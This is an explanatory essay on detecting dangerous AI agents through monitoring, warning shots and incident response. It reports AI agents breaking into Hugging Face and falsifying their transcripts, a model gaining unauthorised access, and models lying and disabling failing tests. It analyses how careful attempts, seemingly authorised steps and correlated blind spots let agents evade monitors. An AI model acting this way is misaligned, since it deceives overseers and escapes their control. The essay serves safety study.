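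False alarms would matter less if dangerous sessions were more common. If 1,000 of the 10 million sessions were dangerous, the same monitor would catch 900 of them, and about one flag in 12 would be correct. A monitor that performs well in a test can therefore be almost unusable in practice. Half the transcripts in Storf and colleagues' test were harmful, and the researchers warn that even slightly imprecise monitors would overwhelm reviewers when scheming is rare.

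Reducing false alarms makes it more important to measure what a monitor misses. UK AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its tests, revised it several times to cut false alarms, and then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

### What zero alerts prove

Suppose reviewers check every flag from 10 million sessions and find nothing dangerous. This is evidence that dangerous sessions are rare, and a short calculation shows how rare.

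Let *p* be the chance that a session contains a case the monitor would detect. If the sessions are similar and independent, the chance of finding no cases in *N* sessions is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. This equals 5% when *pN* is about 3. If *p* were higher than 3/*N*, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say that *p* is below 3/*N* with 95% confidence.

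If monitoring finds no dangerous cases in 10 million sessions, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3 in 10 million. This limit covers only cases that the monitor would detect and reviewers would recognise. If monitoring catches half of all dangerous cases, the limit on the total rate doubles to about 6 in 10 million.

| Share of dangerous cases caught | Upper limit on the rate after no detections in 10 million sessions |
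|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million |
| 50% | 6 in 10 million |
| 10% | 30 in 10 million |
| 1% | 300 in 10 million |

OpenAI's monitor raised no top-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding sessions. This is strong evidence that such serious behavior is rare if the monitor catches most cases of it, but much weaker evidence if it catches 1%.

Developers can estimate what share of attacks their monitoring catches by inserting synthetic attacks into ordinary traffic. If they insert 30 and all 30 reach a reviewer who recognises them, the same rule puts the share missed below about 10%, at least for attacks like those. Anthropic's small test, in which four of five attacks reached researchers, is compatible with a true catch rate from about 28% to more than 99%.

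The rule also applies to false alarms. Storf and colleagues had about 3,750 harmless transcripts. Even if a monitor had flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 0.08%, or 8,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions. It takes millions of harmless examples to show that a monitor is precise enough for very rare events.

### Where the calculation stops working

Sessions are often less independent than the calculation assumes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face read one another's messages, so the roughly 700 that joined in did not decide independently. Companies also run the same agent with the same instructions many times. If 10 million sessions come from 1,000 set-ups, and the set-up alone determines whether an agent misbehaves, then *N* is 1,000 and the limit is 3 in 1,000 set-ups.

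The calculation also doesn't cover activity that the monitor never reads. A clean record from a company's coding agents can't be applied to agents that someone runs on a private machine. Zero alerts are reassuring only if the developer knows the monitor was on. Anthropic wrongly assumed that the filters on its contractors' platforms were on.

Each new model needs its own record, because it may have different tendencies and be better at hiding them. When a developer replaces its main model every few months, much of its evidence is about a model that fewer and fewer people use. The old record is still some evidence about a similar new model, but nobody knows how many sessions with the new model it should count as.

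A clean record is least informative about high-stakes situations, because most sessions give an agent little opportunity to gain power. Perhaps only 100 of the 10 million sessions gave an agent the chance to disable an important safeguard. A clean record in those 100 would show only that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 3% per opportunity, and that limit is far too high to be reassuring. An agent that behaves well because it expects to be caught might also act differently if it believed nobody was watching, or if the prize was large enough to justify the risk.

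Even a very low rate can produce many cases if people use a model enough. At 3 in 10 million, a billion sessions would contain about 300 cases.

### How often might it happen?

In 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research roughly guessed how often scheming-related behaviour occurs in ordinary use. He said that in the summer of 2024 he would have expected it in about one in a million runs, or something similarly low. After seeing models scheme in artificial experiments, he thought it might be more common, perhaps one in 10,000. In 10 million runs, those rates would produce 10 and 1,000 cases respectively.

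Hobbhahn's broad definition included any case in which a model acts covertly against its developer's or user's goals, or even reasons about doing so. Most such cases would not be dangerous power-seeking. He suggested that developers scan at least a million of their own internal sessions to replace guesses like his with measurements.

A clean record could fairly easily rule out the higher guess of one case in 10,000 sessions. Over 10 million sessions, a monitor that caught 1% of cases should find about 10, and its chance of finding none would be about one in 22,000. The lower guess of one in a million is harder to rule out. Over the same number of sessions, that monitor would have about a 90% chance of finding none, while one that caught half the cases would have a less than 1% chance.

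OpenAI's monitor raised no top-severity alerts, but that doesn't rule out either guess, because the top-severity category is much narrower than Hobbhahn's. Its roughly 1,000 moderate alerts match his category more closely, although many came from staff testing the monitor and not all the behaviour was covert. Even if only a tenth of them were genuine cases of the kind Hobbhahn meant, the rate would be higher than one in a million.

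## Should we expect dangerous behaviour to be caught in time?

The public knows about the break-ins of 2026 because somebody eventually noticed them. Researchers disagree about whether people would also notice a more capable agent trying to gain lasting power, and whether they would notice in time to stop it and undo most of what it had done.

Much of this debate is about "warning shots", incidents alarming enough to prompt action but limited enough to recover from. In August, OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a warning shot to the world. Optimists expect many such incidents before any disaster, while pessimists expect few clear ones or doubt that people will respond well to them.

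### Will clumsy attempts come first?

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that the most overconfident AI will attack first. The title refers to a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready. The argument assumes that many AI systems want to take over, that each has to guess when it is strong enough, and that none can wait forever, because people might discover it or a rival might replace it.

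titotal illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 scheming AIs, each of which needs ten years of preparation for a good chance of winning. Their guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The AI with the lowest guess attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, when it is far from ready. With ten AIs the most likely time is 7.5 years, which is still too early. Only with three does the first attack have a decent chance of coming on time.

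The result depends on the AIs guessing independently. A thousand copies of one model would probably make similar guesses, so the number of distinct models matters more than the number of copies. The simulation also lets every AI gather resources for years without anyone noticing until it attacks, so the simulation can't show whether monitoring would catch an AI before then.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to expect early attempts. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects to lose its current goals before it is capable of a takeover might try something partial or clumsy while it can.

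Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make clumsy mistakes, and that weaker AIs might never do anything unmistakably alarming. titotal accepts that the argument for early warnings fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, but thinks such a jump is extremely unlikely.

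The disagreement is therefore largely about how long AI systems will be capable enough to attempt something serious but not capable enough to succeed. Some such period exists, because the agents of 2026 could break into real companies and investigators could trace them afterwards. But those agents were trying to finish tasks or pass tests, so their recklessness is weak evidence of how patiently an agent planning to take over would behave.

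### Victims, bystanders and traces

Even if a developer's monitors fail, somebody else may notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. But production incidents are failures in live services, which customers are more likely to notice than an agent that has given itself an extra login.

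Users are also publicly reporting more incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' posts about misbehaving AI, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The observatory wants AI companies to monitor for serious incidents and disclose them.

Victims are most useful for detecting dangerous behaviour when the harm is concentrated and visible, as it was at Hugging Face. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the provider and the business using an AI system may both be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many people. Only the people affected can then report it, and they may not know that an AI was involved.

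An agent also needs resources to become more powerful, and acquiring them leaves traces such as payments, new accounts and cloud bills. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an escaped AI would start with no money, computing power or important secrets. He worries more about AIs that take over computers inside the developer's own data centre, because the computing power is there. Banks and cloud companies would not see them there.

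### Do developers have enough reason to look?

A developer whose agent breaks into another company risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so it has good reason to find such behaviour early. OpenAI's response to the July attack supports this argument. The company paused some training and evaluation after the attack. In November it said it was monitoring models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

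Before the attack, the same incentives had not been enough. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation which found that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

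*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) includes a similar account from an anonymous OpenAI employee. The employee said the company watched its internal coding agents carefully but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. The employee added that related incidents had been "happening for a while".

Delaying a release costs money immediately, while the benefit of monitoring is uncertain and comes later, if at all. A developer may also reasonably but wrongly judge a particular test to be low-risk. Companies with these incentives are therefore more likely to fix a gap that has already embarrassed them than to look for the next one.

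A company that detects dangerous behaviour still has to decide whether to disclose it. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack, but that the final version lets companies hide such events. OpenAI chose to disclose the attack, but a company would face less pressure to disclose an incident that had no outside victim.

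### The cases nobody caught

Known incidents are a poor guide to how detectable unknown ones are, because people are more likely to catch the easy cases. In April, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an internal copy of Mythos had gained unauthorised access. Booth reports that the company realised this after the model emailed one of its researchers; an agent that sent no such email would be harder to detect.

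Suppose that agents make 100 clumsy attempts to gain power and 20 careful ones, and that overseers catch 90% of the clumsy attempts but only 10% of the careful ones:

| | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy attempts | 90 | 10 |
| Careful attempts | 2 | 18 |

In this example, overseers catch 77% of all attempts but miss nearly all of the careful ones, which matter most. About 98% of the caught attempts are clumsy, while 64% of the missed attempts are careful, so anyone studying only the caught attempts would conclude that agents are worse at hiding than they are.

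In *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satirical story on the blog Astral Codex Ten, demons plan to give their human slaves superhuman strength. The hero asks one demon whether it fears a revolt. The demon is not worried, because it has punished every escape attempt and months have passed without another. But the slaves may have either accepted their situation or learned to wait for a better chance. A developer that trains a model after catching it misbehaving faces the same uncertainty if the misbehaviour stops.

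This argument can be taken too far. If people treat every caught attempt as evidence of danger and every month without one as evidence of concealment, nothing could reassure them. A month without a caught attempt is reassuring to the extent that monitors would have caught bad behaviour if there had been any.

### When every step looks authorised

Some power-seeking involves no single act that a monitor would recognise as wrong. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of a customer-support agent with permission to look up individual records. The agent looks up 200, one at a time, and compiles them into a database. No employee is allowed to export customer data in bulk, but a system that checks each request separately would approve all 200.

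Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, applies similar reasoning to the UK AI Security Institute's test in which agents targeted real people. The institute had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. They could do more than anyone had authorised, and the controls on the test environment worked as designed without preventing this.

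The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three of the American think tank's researchers, describes loss of control as a gradual process. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the researchers, thinks the most dangerous scenario is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late.

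On the other hand, slow accumulation gives overseers more time and more evidence. At the end of each month, a company could list everything an agent can access and compare that with what its job requires. This would show permissions accumulating even if each grant had looked reasonable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives an AI slowly accruing resources as an example of a possible warning shot. But somebody has to make the comparison, and the extra access could be legitimate if the agent's job has grown too.

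### Is detection falling behind?

In December 2026, Verma, another of the institute's researchers, argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities. She noted that developers had moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's break-ins, but argued that stronger barriers didn't remove the need for better detection, because people can't contain or control what they can't see.

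The UK institute's recent finding that models are becoming harder to monitor supports her. OpenAI's wider monitoring need not count against her, because a developer can record more activity without catching more dangerous behaviour. Suppose a developer doubles the share of activity it records from 40% to 80%, but the share of recorded cases it catches halves from 72% to 36% because its models have become more capable. Despite a lot of useful work, it still catches 28.8% of all cases.

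We can't tell whether detection is falling behind in practice, because that depends on which of these changes is faster, and no developer has published the figures needed to compare them. Verma's claim is most convincing for agents that can plan covertly, and less so for agents that crash servers or leave messages for one another.

### Ten attempts instead of one

Optimists can reply that an agent rarely gets everything it wants in one attempt, so even mediocre monitoring should catch an agent that keeps trying. Suppose again that systems record 80% of dangerous cases and that overseers catch 36% of those recorded. The chance of catching one attempt is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, or about 29%. If ten attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.712¹⁰, or about 97%.

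But the attempts may all take place in the same channel, such as one company's private server, so that either all of them are recorded or none are. If there is an 80% chance that somebody records the channel, and a 64% chance of missing each recorded attempt, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is 0.8 × (1 − 0.64¹⁰), or about 79%. More attempts cannot raise it above 80%, because there is a 20% chance that no record exists.

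Other failures can also affect every attempt at once. The 36% includes an 80% chance that reviewers recognise what they read. If this means an 80% chance that they always recognise this kind of behaviour and a 20% chance that they never do, the ceiling falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

| Number of attempts | Independent attempts | All in one channel | One channel, and reviewers always or never recognise the behaviour |
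|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 59% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% | 64% |
| 30 | More than 99.9% | 80% | 64% |

The chance of catching dangerous behaviour is the same under all three assumptions if there is only one attempt. With many attempts, it ranges from not much better than a coin toss to near certainty, depending on the assumption. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer would gain more from using varied kinds of monitoring than from improving a single monitor. Adding a second monitor with the same blind spot would not raise the maximum chance of detection.

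Catching at least one of ten attempts may also be too late. If each attempt has a 71.2% chance of going unnoticed, then even if the attempts are independent, there is a 36% chance that nobody notices any of the first three (0.712³). If three successes give an agent enough access to turn off its monitor, the monitor can't catch the later attempts.

Overseers can also benefit if copies of a model behave alike. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that copies of the same model probably either all scheme or all don't. If a developer catches one copy clearly scheming, the developer has good reason to distrust every other copy, including those it can't monitor, and can stop running the ones it controls.

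### Sceptics about the danger itself

Some people think this debate exaggerates the problem because dangerous power-seeking is unlikely. Thorstad doubts that useful intermediate goals would lead many agents to seize power. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecasting study by Philip Tetlock of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics in the study put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%.

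*It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, also on LessWrong, bases its scepticism on the difficulty of talking today's models into bad behaviour. One commenter objected that models readily lie, disable failing software tests and pretend to have solved problems. Another replied that their models seldom lied to them, partly because they asked questions the models could answer truthfully.

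Both commenters may be describing their experience accurately. Impossible tasks contributed to several of the summer's incidents, and someone who rarely sets such tasks would see much less misbehaviour. A model's resistance to malicious prompts is reassuring about misuse, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when a legitimate task goes badly.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that research on misaligned models is easy to misread. Many of the most alarming examples come from staged experiments in which researchers gave a model conflicting instructions or a chance to evade oversight. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this objection because they affected real companies, though they too began in artificial tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether misbehaviour by existing models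 foreshadows more harmful behaviour.

titotal offers a more general reason for optimism. If many AIs want power, some will be foolish and reveal the problem. If very few do, there will be fewer warnings, but also less danger and many trustworthy AIs to help people respond. The argument is weakest in between, where a few capable models want power and each makes only one or two careful attempts. Repetition would then help overseers very little.

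### When warnings become routine

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to bad news about AI. They write that in 2010 some people thought the world would pay attention if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 models had done both in experiments, and the response was mostly indifference. Each later attempt would be slightly more competent than the last, but people would already be used to hearing about them.

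*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another LessWrong essay, calls this "frog boiling" and lists what an incident needs in order to prompt effective action. The incident has to happen early enough, be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People have to blame AI for it and want to restrain AI development as a result, and somebody has to have a suitable policy ready. The essay concludes that there may never be a warning that prompts an adequate response.

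The essay doesn't apply its criteria to rogue agents, but the July attack meets several of them. It happened over a few days, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. It made less of an impression on people outside the industry, most of whom lost nothing. Backlash is harder to judge because California sued OpenAI, and regulators in Europe and Washington opened inquiries, but developers still released more capable models within months.

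The July attack also led Anthropic to search its own records. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before any of this happened, and their description of the public response now looks too bleak. Their prediction that people would get used to such attacks is harder to dismiss, since a second attack of the same size would surprise fewer people.

A shock may well prompt action, but often it is action that somebody had already prepared. titotal argues that people react strongly to new threats, pointing to decades of airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the effect of Chernobyl on nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States also responded to September 11 by toppling Iraq's largely unrelated government, because some officials already wanted to. They add that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, even though experts could not rule out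 a laboratory leak.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to the term "warning shot" because people say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot, but count an event as one only if it convinces them. People can avoid this circularity by saying in advance which events would change their minds. Otherwise they can explain away each incident afterwards, for instance by pointing out that it occurred during a test or did little harm.

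### From detection to response

Noticing a dangerous agent achieves little unless somebody acts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the response into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. These steps can overlap, and an automatic limit may stop an agent before anyone understands what it was doing. An otherwise good response can fail if the problem is detected too late, because shutting down the agent doesn't undo effects that have already spread to other systems.

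A developer can be slow to understand an incident even after it is public. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the July attack mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The distinction affects the response, because a company can fix a security flaw and keep using the model, but if the model's own tendencies are to blame, the model may find another flaw.

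OpenAI stopped using the research model responsible for most of the attack. This is weak evidence of what a company would do with a profitable model, because OpenAI had never planned to release this one. Withdrawing a leading product would interrupt customers' work and give competitors an advantage. The company would also have to decide while its staff still disagreed about what the evidence meant.

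Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* predicts that the most persuasive evidence will be direct evidence of behaviour, such as a single action that, on investigation, is clearly an attempt to escape or to sabotage research. Statistical signs or worrying results from an artificial experiment would be easier to dispute. But even strong evidence might not lead a company to withdraw the model. A responsible developer might keep using the model if it believed this could help reduce a greater danger from other companies' AI, and a less responsible one might keep using it for the revenue.

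Suspicion alone would probably achieve even less. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he doubted companies would stop using a model just because they thought there was more than a 5% chance it was scheming, particularly if their competitors were less careful.

A Redwood Research post proposes a minimum policy for a company that finds one of its models seriously trying to escape or sabotage research in normal use. The company should disclose this publicly and stop virtually all use of that model and any other model at least as capable, even if it believes it has fixed the problem. It should resume only if independent experts in AI safety conclude that resuming is the best way for it to reduce risk, and it should publish the reasons first. The post's author guesses that companies would not be this responsible.

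Evidence that persuades a safety team may not persuade anyone else. In Tetlock's study, the finding most likely to change minds was an independent evaluation showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, even that would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 1%. A policymaker who believed the new figure might still see no reason to stop a valuable technology. The post also mentions a researcher who would need to see an AI take control of a data centre, by which time it would probably be too late to respond.

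Competition could weaken the response further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In a simplified version, the winner gains *V*, the loser gains a much smaller *S*, and a disaster with probability *p* costs both of them *D*. Winning is then worth *V* − *pD* and losing *S* − *pD*, so the advantage of winning is *V* − *S*, whatever the value of *D*. A warning shot that convinces both developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought therefore gives neither a reason to slow down.

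A warning shot may even speed developers up. If a developer believes that its own AI is less likely to cause disaster than its rival's, the advantage of winning becomes *V* − *S* + (*p*₍rival₎ − *p*₍own₎)*D*, which grows with the cost of disaster, *D*. Each developer could believe that its own AI is the safer one. The model assumes that disaster would cost both developers the same, but lawsuits and fines fall mainly on the company responsible. The paper accepts that a warning shot could slow developers down if it were severe enough to make governments impose such liability.

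Governments also have reasons not to restrict AI. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, argues that an early-warning system for AI takeover could be very valuable, since a real threat would justify extreme action. But AI also promises large benefits, so restricting it would mean giving up some of those benefits and would attract fierce opposition. Giving one regulator the power to halt all AI development would also be dangerous, because that regulator would have enormous control.

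Agreeing on thresholds before an incident would leave less to argue about during one. Other industries set theirs partly by studying near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules that require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules that use near-miss data to manage risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Such a system could cover agents' failed attempts to get administrator access as well as successful ones.

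The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a five-level severity scale. Its report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. Verma explains in the institute's interview that levels three and four differ mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. At level three, several warning signs may have appeared together, but people can intervene. At level four, people may be losing that ability, and the AI may be concealing its actions or working against safety measures.

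In the July attack, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts and did real damage, which suggests level four, but staff could still shut them down, which suggests level three. A government using the scale would need to decide in advance which of these matters more.
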